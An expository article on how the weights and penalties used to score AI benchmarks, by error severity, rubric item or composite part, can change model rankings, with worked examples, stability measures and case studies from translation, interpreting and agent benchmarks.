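*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, such as managing files or travel bookings. In each pair, the agent should complete one task but decline the other because of a single change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool. The agent gets credit for declining only if it explicitly refuses or asks for clarification. It gets no credit for halting silently or for acting before it objects, as when it cancels a flight and only then notices that the rebooking instructions contradict each other.

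Whether silent inaction deserves some credit depends on how the model is used. If a supervisor checks every booking, silence wastes a few minutes, but a traveller who discovers at the airport that there is no booking loses much more.

Liu and colleagues also prevent a model from scoring well by declining everything. Their main measure gives credit for a pair only if the agent handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always refuses or always acts scores 0%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. The drawback is that failing to do a valid task loses the same point as doing a harmful one, even if one mistake is far more serious.

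### Unknown costs

Evaluators seldom know how much harm a mistake will cause. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues call a penalty based on real harm ideal but impractical, because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. For example, they say a made-up elevator capacity is more dangerous than a made-up meaning for an acronym.

To measure part of the calculation, a company can plant known errors in a sample of drafts and count how many its editor finds. The cost of an error that gets through is harder to estimate, especially if such errors are rare or the cost falls on someone outside the company.

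An evaluator can instead publish scores over a range of penalties and let readers choose. Readers only need to know whether *k* is above or below the crossover. Someone choosing between Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.7 Max, for example, only has to decide whether a wrong answer does more than a third as much harm as a right answer does good, which is easy to decide for most clinical questions.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) uses a range of penalties to compare three commercial systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. Its main penalty is 4, and it reports that OpenAI's system came first at every penalty from 1 to 9. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the other two systems, so the result doesn't favour their employer's product.

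The choice of range still affects the rankings. Google's Gemini system had the highest accuracy, 96.8% against 94.8% for OpenAI's, but their published rates imply that OpenAI's overtakes it at a penalty of roughly 0.5, just below the range. Within the range, Gemini is second at a penalty of 4, but CustomGPT.ai overtakes it somewhere between 5 and 6. A range that starts at 0 would show both changes.

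Publishing each model's rates of right, wrong and declined answers is better still, because readers can then calculate the crossovers themselves. With three or more severity levels, they would also need each model's error rate at every level, because the ranking depends on several penalties and no single crossover describes it.

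## When a change of weights can reorder models

Two models tie at a single crossover weight when the score has one penalty, but they can tie at many combinations of weights when it has several. Setting the two models' scores equal gives all of these combinations.

Only the ratios between weights matter, so in the four-model example the penalty for a slip can stay at 1 point. Call the penalty for a wrong method *m* and the penalty for a fabrication *f*. Model A made 18 slips, one wrong-method error and one fabrication, so it scores 18 + *m* + *f*. Model B scores 4 + 8*m* + 2*f*. The gap between them is

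B's score − A's score = 7*m* + *f* − 14.

A made 14 more slips than B, while B made seven more wrong-method errors and one more fabrication. A ranks ahead when the total penalty for B's extra errors is larger than the total for A's extra slips. If a slip is penalized 1 point, a wrong-method error *m* points and a fabrication *f* points, this happens when 7*m* + *f* is greater than 14. The sum is 8 at weights of 1/1/1, which puts B ahead, and 17 at 1/2/3, which puts A ahead.

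| Pair | Second model's score minus first's | First model ranks ahead when |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7*m* + *f* − 14 | 7*m* + *f* > 14 |
| A and C | 2*m* + *f* − 6 | 2*m* + *f* > 6 |
| A and D | *m* + *f* | Always |
| B and C | 8 − 5*m* | *m* < 1.6 |
| B and D | 14 − 6*m* | *m* < 2.33 |
| C and D | 6 − *m* | *m* < 6 |

The fabrication penalty, *f*, cancels out in the last three rows because B, C and D each made two fabrications. Raising it from 25 points to 100 therefore can't change the order of these three models. B ranks ahead of C when *m* is below 1.6.

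The gap between two models' scores is linear in the weights, so each extra point on a given penalty changes the gap by the same amount. Therefore, if one model overtakes another as a single penalty rises, it stays ahead at every higher value of that penalty.

Because totals are linear in the weights, it is also easy to use published scores to find the weights at which two models tie. *StoreBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models run an online shop, combines scores for business results, reliability and continuity into a total, where higher is better. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.552 to 0.538. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 0.619 to 0.608. Moving 0.2 of the weight from business results to reliability changes Gemini's lead of 0.014 into a deficit of 0.011, so the models tie when about 0.11 has moved, at weights of roughly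 0.59, 0.31 and 0.1.

This works for any weighted sum or average. It fails for scores with floors or caps, so an evaluator who uses those has to re-score every answer under the new weights.

### Dominance

Model A beats Model D at any positive penalties. An evaluator can find this out without trying any weights by counting, for each severity level, the errors at that level or worse. Let *T*₁ be the number of errors of any kind, *T*₂ the number at least as serious as a wrong method, and *T*₃ the number of fabrications.

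| Model | *T*₁ | *T*₂ | *T*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 14 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 17 | 5 | 2 |
| D | 22 | 4 | 2 |

The number of slips is *T*₁ − *T*₂, and the number of wrong-method errors is *T*₂ − *T*₃. Putting these into the weighted error score and collecting terms gives

score = *w*₁*T*₁ + (*w*₂ − *w*₁)*T*₂ + (*w*₃ − *w*₂)*T*₃.

Every error adds *w*₁ to the total penalty, an error at the second level or worse adds a further *w*₂ − *w*₁, and a fabrication adds another *w*₃ − *w*₂. For Model A at 1/5/25, the total is 20 + 4 × 2 + 20 × 1 = 48, as before.

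If the penalty never falls as errors get more severe, none of the three multipliers is negative. So if, at each level, one model's *T* is no larger than another's, its score is never higher, and it dominates the other model. Model A dominates D because its *T* values are 20, 2 and 1, while D's are 22, 4 and 2.

Conversely, if a model has a larger *T* than another at some level, some set of weights ranks it lower, because weights of 1/1/1 compare the models on *T*₁ alone, 0/1/1 on *T*₂ alone, and 0/0/1 on *T*₃ alone. A has more errors than B but fewer serious ones, so neither dominates. Dominance can order only one of the six pairs, A and D.

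Economists use the same test to compare lotteries and call it first-order stochastic dominance. *A Random Rule Model* (2026) defines one lottery as dominating another if, for every amount, it offers at least as high a chance of paying that amount or more. For errors, the amounts are losses, so lower chances are better.

Dominance requires only that errors be ranked by severity, which experts can usually defend, without specifying how many times worse one error is than another. But when each wrong answer contains one error, *T*₁ is the number of wrong answers, so a less accurate model can never dominate a more accurate one. Anyone who ranks the less accurate model higher therefore has to justify how much worse the serious errors are.

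Dominance can shorten a list even when it doesn't choose a winner. In the 1970s, policymakers in Denver couldn't agree on how to weight stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders when choosing a bullet for the city's police. Dawes points out in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that for all but eight of the bullets, some other bullet was at least as good on both stopping power and risk of harm, and better on at least one. Any weighting would have picked one of those eight.

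### A map of the weights

Weight space is the set of all possible weights. If the penalty for a slip is fixed at 1, the space is two-dimensional, and each point is one choice of *m* and *f*. Each tie in the table of pairs is a straight line through this space, with a different model of the pair ahead on each side. If the penalty for a slip can also vary, the space is three-dimensional and each tie is a plane.

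Together, the lines divide the map into regions, and the ranking is the same throughout each region. Four models could come in 24 orders, but only eight occur when a worse error never costs less. With *f* fixed at 25, raising *m* from 1 takes the ranking through four of them:

- A, B, C, D until *m* reaches 1.6
- A, C, B, D until *m* reaches 2.33
- A, C, D, B until *m* reaches 6
- A, D, C, B after that.

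B falls from second to last although the penalty for a fabrication never changes.

*The General Stability of Ranking* (Chen and Jagadish, 2026) explains that these regions are convex, so if two sets of weights produce the same ranking, every mixture of them does too. The top four models on *StoreBench* keep their places under the two weightings above and under a third that counts only business results, so they also keep their places under every mixture of the three.

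If a range of weights is bounded by straight lines, convexity means an evaluator can check whether one model beats another throughout the range by testing only its corners. For penalties that never fall with severity and go no higher than 25, the corners are 1/1/1, 1/1/25 and 1/25/25. C beats D at the first two but loses by 137 points to 118 at the third.

### How much of the map a ranking covers

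A ranking that holds across a large region of possible weights stays the same under many changes of weights. *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (2018) therefore measures a ranking's stability as the share of acceptable sets of weights that produce it, which Chen and Jagadish call "exact stability". This share equals the chance that a set of weights drawn at random from the acceptable ones reproduces the whole ranking.

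Suppose an evaluator accepts any penalties with 1 ≤ *m* ≤ *f* ≤ 25 and treats every point in that range as equally likely. The ranking at 1/5/25, which is A, C, D, B, has an exact stability of 26.5%. It is less fragile than this figure suggests, because another 62.7% of the range gives A, D, C, B, which differs only in the order of C and D.

General stability, which Chen and Jagadish propose as an alternative, gives partial credit for similar rankings:

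general stability = sum of (a ranking's share of the acceptable weights × *e*^(−distance)),

where the distance says how much that ranking differs from the one being tested. An identical ranking has a distance of 0 and gets full credit. A distance of 1 earns a credit of 0.37, and a distance of 4 earns 0.02.

In their numerical example, four rankings cover 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of the acceptable weights. The first and last both have an exact stability of 0.2. The two middle rankings are at a distance of 1 from the first but 4 from the last, and the first and last are 5 apart. The general stability of the first is

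0.2 + 0.6*e*⁻¹ + 0.2*e*⁻⁵ = 0.4221,

and that of the last is

0.2 + 0.6*e*⁻⁴ + 0.2*e*⁻⁵ = 0.2123.

The first ranking is about twice as stable because most of the other acceptable weights give something close to it.

For the four models, a simple distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of models they put in opposite order. With this distance, the ranking A, C, D, B has a general stability of about 0.52, roughly double its exact stability. Someone who cares only about the winner can instead set the distance to 0 for rankings with the same winner and to infinity for all others. A's first place then has a stability of 99.2%.

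Exact stability and general stability can differ greatly when there are more items to rank. Chen and Jagadish ranked 30 universities on eight equally weighted attributes and then drew two million random sets of weights. Only ten sets reproduced the full ranking, an exact stability of five in a million. General stability was 0.9933, using a distance that counts changes near the top most heavily. At least four of the original top five stayed in the top five in 98% of the draws.

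### Which weights are acceptable

A stability figure depends on which weights the evaluator considers and how likely each is. The next table shows how often each of the four models comes first under three choices of weights and likelihoods. In all three, a worse error carries at least as large a penalty as a milder one. D never comes first because A dominates it.

| Acceptable penalties | A first | B first | C first |
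|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3, even in points | 37.1% | 50.9% | 12.0% |
| Up to 25, even in points | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Up to 25, even in ratios | 86.4% | 12.3% | 1.3% |

An evaluator who allows penalties up to 3 would find that B usually wins, and one who allows penalties up to 25 would find that A almost always does. The third row covers the same range as the second but makes a penalty between 1 and 5 as likely as one between 5 and 25. Small penalties therefore come up more often, which raises B's share about sixteenfold. A claim that a model wins for 99% of weights means little unless the evaluator can justify both the range and how they sampled from it.

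Changing the weights can also reorder models on real scores. *BenchScope* (2026) re-ranked the 4,576 models on a public leaderboard that averages six benchmarks, using 10,000 random sets of weights. The top model changed in 12% of trials when the weights were sampled mostly near equality, in 38% when every set was equally likely, and in 63% when the sampling favoured extreme weights.

Those weights apply to benchmarks, which have no natural order of importance. Severity levels do, so their weights can be required to rise with severity. With three levels, this rules out five of the six possible orders.

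### Why weights often matter little

Psychologists have long known that changing the weights in a total often barely affects it. *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) traces this to a theorem that Wilks proved in 1938. If a total combines many measures that are scored in the same direction and tend to rise and fall together, almost any two sets of weights give nearly the same result. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) defends the claim in its title on the grounds that the rank order stays almost constant.

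Dawes describes an experiment that used ten measures to predict graduate students' grades. When the weights were random, with only their signs fixed in advance, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.51 with the actual grades. The correlation was 0.60 with equal weights and 0.69 with the best possible weights for that sample. Even two unrelated measures, *X* and *Y*, give similar totals under different weights, since *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80.

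Wainer also tried to calculate how much accuracy equal weights lose. If the ideal weights for *k* uncorrelated measures are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, Wainer put the average loss from using 0.5 for every measure at *k*/96 of the variation in the outcome. The calculation omits a factor of two, so the loss should be *k*/48, or about 6% for three measures. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, showed that these assumptions can't hold for more than three measures, because four or more would together explain over 100% of the variation.

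Rozeboom's own formula is more useful here. For uncorrelated measures with equal spread, the correlation between a weighted total and an unweighted one is

1 ÷ √(1 + *v*²),

where *v* is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. This gives 0.93 for weights of 1/2/3 and 0.70 for 1/5/25. If the measures were normally distributed, moving from equal weights to 1/2/3 would reverse about 12% of pairs of models, and moving to 1/5/25 would reverse about 25%. If each pair of measures also had a correlation of 0.8, the second figure would fall to about 9%.

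Error counts may not meet these conditions. Most severity scales have only three or four levels, while Wilks's theorem concerns many measures. The counts also may not rise and fall together. In the four-model example, slips and wrong-method errors have a correlation of −0.97, which is why the ranking changes easily.

Correlations also depend on which models the evaluator compares. *BenchScope* reports a correlation of about 0.5 between a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark across all 4,576 models, but −0.64 among 188 mostly well-known ones. Correlations between error counts at different severity levels could vary in the same way. A strong model probably makes fewer errors of every kind than a weak one, while two models of similar strength may have different weaknesses.

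Dawes adds that the measures must first be put on a common scale, but raw error counts are not on one. Across the four models, the standard deviation is 5.7 for slips, 2.7 for wrong methods and 0.4 for fabrications. Multiplying these standard deviations by the penalties of 1, 5 and 25 gives 5.7, 13.5 and 10.8. Wrong methods therefore influence the 1/5/25 ranking more than fabrications do, although each fabrication carries a penalty five times as large.

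A large enough gap in total errors keeps two models in the same order, even when the model with fewer errors makes more of the severe ones. If the highest penalty is *r* times the lowest, a model with more than *r* times as many errors as another always has the worse score, whatever the mix of errors. That threshold is three times as many errors with penalties of 1/2/3 and 25 times as many with 1/5/25, a gap that few pairs of models on a leaderboard would exceed.

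Two rankings can agree closely overall and still have different leaders, because the top models may be nearly tied. When *BenchScope* drops one of the six benchmarks, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero, the new ranking has a Kendall's tau of 0.946 with the old one, but the leader falls to fourth.

A narrow range of weights also limits the effect. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a thesis from November 2026, tested a system that answers questions about UK building rules. The weights applied to questions rather than types of error, with 3 for life safety, 2 for compliance and 1 for general matters. The weighted error rate is the total weight of the wrongly answered questions divided by the total weight of all the questions.

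The 150 questions had a total weight of 386. Each wrong answer adds at most 3 to the weighted errors, so the weighted rate can be at most

3 × 150 ÷ 386 = 1.166

times the ordinary one, an increase of 17%. The actual increase was about 4%.

This ceiling is low because most of the questions already had the highest weight. It limits only how much weighting can raise an error rate. A wrong answer on a life-safety question counts as 1.17 ordinary errors, but one on a general question counts as 0.39. Two systems with the same number of errors could therefore have weighted error rates that differ by up to a factor of three.

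## What happened when evaluators varied their weights

An evaluator who doubts a set of weights can run a sensitivity analysis, recomputing the scores or rankings under other weights to see what changes. In some published analyses almost nothing changed, but in one competition most of the alternative weightings tested produced a different winner.

Part of the difference comes from what the weights apply to. Some evaluators tested severity weights directly by changing the penalty for each severity level. Others changed the value of rubric items or how much each part of a composite score counts, such as planning and execution, neither of which tests severity weights directly.

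### Penalties for major and minor errors

Simultaneous interpreters translate while the speaker is still talking, and several companies now sell software that does the same. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) compared five of these systems with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students, all working from English into Chinese. They interpreted two parts of a prepared speech by former British prime minister Rishi Sunak and two parts of an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic.

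Two raters marked major errors, which damage the main message of a passage, and minor errors, which only make it less precise. Ding counted one major error as much as five minor ones because five was the most common answer in an informal survey of ten working interpreters. Ding then recomputed the results at 3:1, at 10:1 and with minor errors left out. The table shows how many of the 26 human performances the two strongest systems beat.

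| Major : minor | System B, speech part 1 | System B, speech part 2 | System B, interview part 1 | System B, interview part 2 | System E, speech part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 | 22 | 22 | 3 | 5 | 17 |
| 5:1 | 22 | 21 | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| 10:1 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Major only | 21 | 15 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

System B's position hardly changes on three of the four texts, but on the fourth, the second part of the speech, it falls steadily as the weight on major errors increases.

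The error counts explain the fall. On that text, System B made five major errors and ten minor ones. One interpreter made two major errors and 23 minor ones. If a major error costs *r* times as much as a minor one, they tie when

5*r* + 10 = 2*r* + 23,

which gives *r* = 4.3. System B is therefore ahead at 3:1 and behind at 5:1. Another interpreter, with four major errors and 16 minor ones, overtakes System B at a ratio of 6. The best interpreters mostly left out details, which is usually a minor error, while System B kept the details but got more of the meaning wrong.

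Ding concludes that, whatever the ratio, the best machines compete with people on a prepared speech but not on a spontaneous interview. The figures support this, since System B beats at least 15 people on either part of the speech and at most six on either part of the interview. Ding's more specific claim that System E is "within or near the upper human range" on the speech is less secure, because on the second part System E beats 17 people at 3:1 but only ten when minor errors don't count.

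Translation data show less movement. Freitag and colleagues, who settled on a penalty of 5 for major errors because it gave stable rankings, published each system's average penalty from major and minor errors separately. Anyone can therefore recompute their English-to-German ranking with equal penalties. The published figures for major errors already include the factor of five, so they have to be divided by 5 before adding the minor ones. Four of the ten entries change places:

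| System | Major, as published | Major ÷ 5 | Minor | Score with equal penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPPO | 1.07 | 0.214 | 1.19 | 1.404 |
| eTranslation | 1.18 | 0.236 | 1.16 | 1.396 |
| Huoshan | 1.23 | 0.246 | 1.23 | 1.476 |
| Online-B | 1.34 | 0.268 | 1.20 | 1.468 |

Lower scores are better, so eTranslation passes OPPO and Online-B passes Huoshan. The other six systems keep their places, and Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings is 0.91. In 42 of the 45 pairs, one system has both fewer major errors and fewer errors overall, so it stays ahead at any penalty of 1 or more for a major error.

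Both swaps are too small to trust, because the gap is 0.008 points in each case and the published figures have only two decimal places. OPPO and eTranslation tie at a major penalty of about 1.4, but rounding alone could put the true tie point anywhere from 0.8 to 2. If it were below 1, the two systems would not swap places at equal penalties.

Two categories add uncertainty. After the division, a passage too garbled to analyse still counts as five errors, and a minor punctuation error counts as a tenth of one. For some systems, the major and minor columns also add up to 0.06 more than the published total, which rounding can't explain. An exact recalculation would need the original annotations.

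The same calculation for Chinese-to-English reverses the order of four pairs and gives a tau of 0.82. WeChat's system replaces VolcTrans as the best machine system, but by only 0.004 points. Rounding could explain every swap except THUNLP's move past OPPO.

### Values for rubric items

A rubric usually has many more parts than a severity scale. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, the first step of US military planning, in which staff read a large file of documents and set out the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Experts wrote ten fictional crises and 1,257 pass-or-fail rubric items. The tested models write a brief of at most 3,000 words on each crisis, and a grader model checks it against the items for that crisis.

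| Importance | Weight | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +9 | 484 |
| Important | +5 | 536 |
| Slightly important | +2 | 80 |
| Detrimental | −5 | 82 |
| Critically detrimental | −9 | 75 |

The positive items are things a brief should contain, and the negative ones are specific mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. The score is

(weight of positive items met − penalties for mistakes made) ÷ total weight of positive items.

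A brief that meets every requirement and makes none of the listed mistakes scores 1. Suppose a rubric has three positive items worth 9, 5 and 2 and one mistake with a penalty of 9. A brief that meets the first two items and avoids the mistake scores 14 ÷ 16 = 0.875. One that meets all three but makes the mistake scores (16 − 9) ÷ 16 = 0.44, and one that meets none and makes the mistake scores −0.56. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues don't raise negative scores to zero, because that would hide the mistakes that the negative items are meant to catch.

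They compared this ranking with one based on the share of items each model got right, and found a Spearman's rho of 0.99. The first eight models are in the same order in both. The only reversals are that, when every item counts equally, Nemotron 3 Ultra drops below MiniMax M3 and Claude Fable 5.1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro drops below Mistral Medium 3.5.

The weights were unlikely to change more than this. Four-fifths of the items are either critically important or important, so most items have a weight of 9 or 5. Even if success on one item were unrelated to success on another, Rozeboom's formula would give a correlation of about 0.95 between the weighted and unweighted totals. Models that do well on one kind of item also tend to do well on the others, which raises the correlation further.

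The comparison also provides little evidence about the effect of heavier penalties for mistakes. The developers describe a critically detrimental item as "a wrong move partial credit must not offset", but credit for one critically important item offsets it. An average crisis has about 720 points of positive weight, so one such mistake lowers the score by only about 0.0125.

GPT-6 Astra made the fewest listed mistakes, 3.1 per brief, but ranks fifth with a score of 0.485. Claude Opus 5 made 4.0 and ranks third with 0.514. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that Astra would overtake Opus if the penalties were about four times as large. An evaluator who thinks a planner's false statements are much worse than its omissions might choose penalties that large, but the equal-weight comparison doesn't test them.

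Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) tried more alternatives in *BankerToolBench*. They worked with 502 current and former investment bankers to build 100 tasks, such as valuing a company in a spreadsheet or preparing slides for a client. The tasks average 150 rubric items each, and an item is worth 1 point if nice to have, 3 if minor, 5 if major and 10 if critical. A model's score is the percentage of the available points it earns, averaged over the tasks.

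When evaluators replaced the 1/3/5/10 weights with each of three other scales, none of the nine models moved more than one place, and Kendall's tau between the original and new rankings was at least 0.944. Nine models make 36 pairs, and reversing one pair gives a tau of 34 ÷ 36 = 0.944, so each alternative scale changed the order of at most one pair.

Changing the scoring rule had a much larger effect than changing the weights. If a model has to pass every critical item for its work to count, GPT-5.4 succeeds on 2% of tasks, seven other models on 1% each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on none. GPT-5.4 still leads, but seven of the nine models are now tied.

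### Parts of a composite score

Composite scores have given the least stable results. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, asked 37 language models to answer a workplace survey as if they were particular Lithuanian employees, then checked how closely the answers resembled those of real people. Their score combines five measures: the spread of answers (25%), the correlations between answers (25%), two measures of the survey's internal structure (20% each), and differences between demographic groups (10%).

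With all five measures weighted equally, the ranking was nearly the same as the original (Spearman's rho of 0.99), and MiniMax-M3 still came first. When only the correlations and the consistency of answers within each scale counted, rho fell to 0.50 and MiniMax-M2.7 came first. This second reweighting is drastic because it ignores the other three measures.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a language model imitates people better than ordinary statistics can. For comparison, they fitted a statistical model to the answers of other employees. Under the original weights, it scored 0.82 and the best language model scored 0.81. The language model led by 0.79 to 0.77 with equal weights, and by 0.80 to 0.70 with weights that favoured its strengths. Switching from the original weights to equal weights left the order of the language models almost unchanged, but it moved the best one from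 slightly behind the statistical model to slightly ahead.

The ranking in a competition for AI agents that maintain industrial equipment was even more sensitive to the weights. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) re-examined the final ranking of 11 teams in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*. Planning had 40% of the weight and execution had 60%. The winner, Smart Maintenance Crew, scored 56.5 on planning and 57.3 on execution. WaterLevel scored 60.0 and 54.6 and came second by 0.227 points. The two teams tie when execution has 56.4% of the weight, so moving less than four percentage points from execution to planning would have made WaterLevel the winner.

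The organisers had also made a mistake with units. One component, which measured how well an agent's output matched the expected meaning, was supposed to count for 10% of each track's score. But it ran from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it never added more than 0.05 points. Converting it to a percentage would have put WaterLevel first and swapped the third and fourth teams.

Patel and colleagues tested 80 combinations of the execution weight and the scale of this component. The official winner stayed first in 44% of them, and the average tau with the official ranking was 0.61. The scale had a larger effect than the track weights.

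These figures partly reflect the range of weights tested. The execution weight ran from 0 to 1, and few people would accept a ranking that ignores either track. With all the weight on execution and the component left on its original scale, the team that officially came ninth would win by 0.005 points. But WaterLevel wins at equal weights, which isn't an extreme choice.

In *ReFigBench*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculated the weights at which the ranking changes instead of trying a few alternatives. They asked AI agents to rebuild 1,000 scientific diagrams as PowerPoint slides, using either ordinary code or specialized slide-making tools. The rubric gives 20 points for text, 30 for structure, 15 for layout, 25 for editability (how easily someone could change the slide) and 10 for visual detail.

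The specialized tools usually produced slides that looked better but were harder to edit, so whether they help depends on the weight given to editability. They raised GPT-5.5's score by 3.2 points when the model ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Fan and colleagues found that this gain would last until editability made up nearly half the rubric. Based on the average scores, the gain disappears when editability is worth about 45 of the 100 points, if the other four parts shrink in proportion. In three other cases, the tools lowered the score, and they would have raised it only if editability counted for almost nothing.

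MiniMax-M3 scored 66.1 with either method, so its crossover is close to the weights the benchmark already uses. Fan and colleagues also report that any editability weight between 10 and 40 produces a ranking of all ten configurations that correlates with the original at 0.95 or higher. That correlation doesn't help someone choose between the two methods for MiniMax-M3, but the crossover shows that the choice depends on how much they value editable slides.

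### Why some rankings moved and others didn't

| Study | Parts that were weighted | Alternatives tried | Agreement with the original ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitag and colleagues, English–German, recomputed | Major and minor errors | 1 | Tau 0.91 |
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | 1,257 rubric items | 1 | Rho 0.99 |
| Lau and colleagues | About 150 rubric items per task | 3 | Tau at least 0.944 |
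| Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė | 5 measures | 3 | Rho 0.99 with equal weights, 0.50 with two measures |
| Patel and colleagues | 2 tracks and the scale of one component | 80 | Average tau 0.61 |

Tau is usually lower than rho, so the figures in the last column are only roughly comparable. But this difference is too small to explain the contrast between the rubrics and the competition.

Rankings based on rubrics probably barely moved because the weight was divided among so many items. Doubling the value of one item out of 150 hardly changes a total, and changes to many items partly cancel out unless one model is consistently better at the items that gained weight. In a competition with only two tracks, each track's weight has a larger effect on the total. Patel and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.41 between teams' best planning and execution scores, so changing the track weights rewarded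 different teams. With so few teams, that correlation could easily be due to chance.

The size of the change in weights matters too. Rho was 0.99 after a small change, from weights of 9 and 5 to equal weights, and 0.50 after a very large one, the removal of three of five measures. This difference doesn't prove that rubrics are inherently more stable than composites, because Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė got 0.99 from a composite when they made a small change.

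Severity weights seem to affect rankings mainly when the competitors make different kinds of mistakes. The German translation systems with more major errors mostly had more minor ones as well, so the penalty hardly affected their ranking. System B and the best interpreters made different kinds of mistakes, and the penalty decided which of them ranked higher. Rankings of reasoning models are likely to be more sensitive to the penalty when one model leaves out steps and another fills every gap with an invented fact than when all the models tend to fail in the same way. None of these studies tested this on mathematical or scientific reasoning.

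### What these checks miss

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues write that their weights "do not decide the ranking", but they tested only one alternative, which was milder than the original. To support a claim this broad, they would also need to test steeper weights and to vary the penalties for mistakes separately from the rewards for good content. Ding's test was better because it used ratios both above and below 5:1.

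The correlation can also be high when the leader changes, as it was in *BenchScope*. With 37 models, the leader could fall to eleventh while all the others kept their order, and rho would still round to 0.99. This didn't happen in the survey study, but the correlation alone doesn't show that. With 20 models, swapping first and second place gives a tau of 0.989. A company that plans to buy only one model needs to know whether the leader changed, and the order of the other 18 doesn't affect its choice.

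Checking only the direction of an effect is an even weaker test. In *Knowledge or Calculator?*, Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) found that giving financial agents expert-written instructions and tools raised the agents' average score by 16.2 points, and that the effects kept the same sign under ten scoring variants. An effect could shrink from 16 points to one without changing sign, which would matter to anyone deciding whether the tools are worth their cost.

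The most serious gap in these checks is that they usually apply new weights to one fixed set of answers, so they don't account for chance in the answers themselves. In *MA-Bench*, the 95% intervals extend about 0.08 either side of each score, while third and fourth place are only 0.009 apart. Even if those two models keep their order under every weighting, they could easily swap places on a different set of ten crises.

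Each track of the maintenance competition used 11 public tasks and 11 hidden ones. A single hidden planning task was worth about 1.09 points in the final score, nearly five times the winner's margin, so one more success or failure could have mattered as much as the choice of weights.

Crossover weights are also less exact than they look. In Ding's study, each system interpreted each text once. At a ratio of 6, System B tied with the interpreter who made four major errors. One more major error by System B would have moved the tie to a ratio of 3, and one fewer would have put System B ahead at every ratio.

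### A sounder way to test the weights

Patel and colleagues recommend putting all the parts of a composite on a common scale before adding them up, or publishing a robustness check over a range of weights. Evaluators should do both where they can. For severity weights, a fuller procedure would be:

1. Decide which result needs checking. It may be the winner, the order of two particular models or the full ranking, and a result can be stable for one of these and not for another.
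2. Publish each model's error profile, preferably for every question, and put any other measures in the score on a common scale.
3. Choose the range of acceptable penalties before seeing the scores, and give a reason for it. The range could come from estimated costs or from the spread of experts' answers to a question like Ding's. It should normally include weights both milder and steeper than the main set.
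4. Look for pairs in which one model dominates the other, and calculate the crossover weights for the remaining pairs that matter. If the score has floors or caps, rescore the answers under many sets of weights instead.
5. Draw new samples from the questions, with repeats allowed, and rank the models again under several sets of weights in each sample. Use the same sampled questions for every model. If models' answers vary from run to run, sample from several runs as well.
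6. Report the crossover weights, the best and worst rank of each model, and how often the leader stays first. A rank correlation can accompany these figures but shouldn't replace them.

The fifth step separates disagreement about weights from a lack of data. In the earlier examples, Model X made 100 slips and 6 fabrications on 1,000 questions, while Model Y made 140 slips and 2 fabrications. If the penalty for a slip is 1 point, the models tie when the penalty for a fabrication is 10.

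Suppose an evaluator can justify deducting anywhere from 12 to 25 points for a fabrication. Model Y wins at every penalty in that range, but it would win in only about 60% of new samples of questions at a penalty of 12 and about 80% at 25. Varying only the weights would therefore make the result look more stable than it is. The evaluator needs more test questions, and debating the penalty further won't help much.

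Suppose another evaluator accepts any penalty from 5 to 25, and tested both models on 10,000 questions and found the same error rates. Model X would win in more than 99% of new samples at a penalty of 5, and Model Y would at a penalty of 25. More data can't settle this comparison, so the evaluator has to either decide how bad a fabrication is or report that the choice of model depends on it.

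## How far graders agree on severity

Graders mislabel some errors, which adds random variation to a weighted score beyond that from the choice of questions. Steeper penalties increase the effect of each wrong label on the score.

Suppose a grader mistakes 5% of slips for fabrications. Model A in the four-model example made 18 slips, so on average 0.9 of them get the wrong label. At 1/5/25, each one adds 24 points, and A's expected total rises by 21.6, from 48 to 69.6. At 1/2/3, each one adds only 2 points, and the total rises by 1.8, from 23 to 24.8. The same mistakes raise the score by 45% on the steep scale and 8% on the gentle one. In general,

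expected change = number of errors × share mislabeled × difference between the two penalties.

A grader with the same 5% rate for every model still does more harm to models that make many slips.

| Model | Slips | 1/5/25, correct labels | 1/5/25, 5% mislabeled | 1/2/3, correct labels | 1/2/3, 5% mislabeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 48 | 69.6 | 23 | 24.8 |
| B | 4 | 94 | 98.8 | 26 | 26.4 |
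| C | 12 | 77 | 91.4 | 24 | 25.2 |
| D | 18 | 78 | 99.6 | 28 | 29.8 |

At 1/5/25, B overtakes D, which made 14 more slips. The order at 1/2/3 doesn't change.

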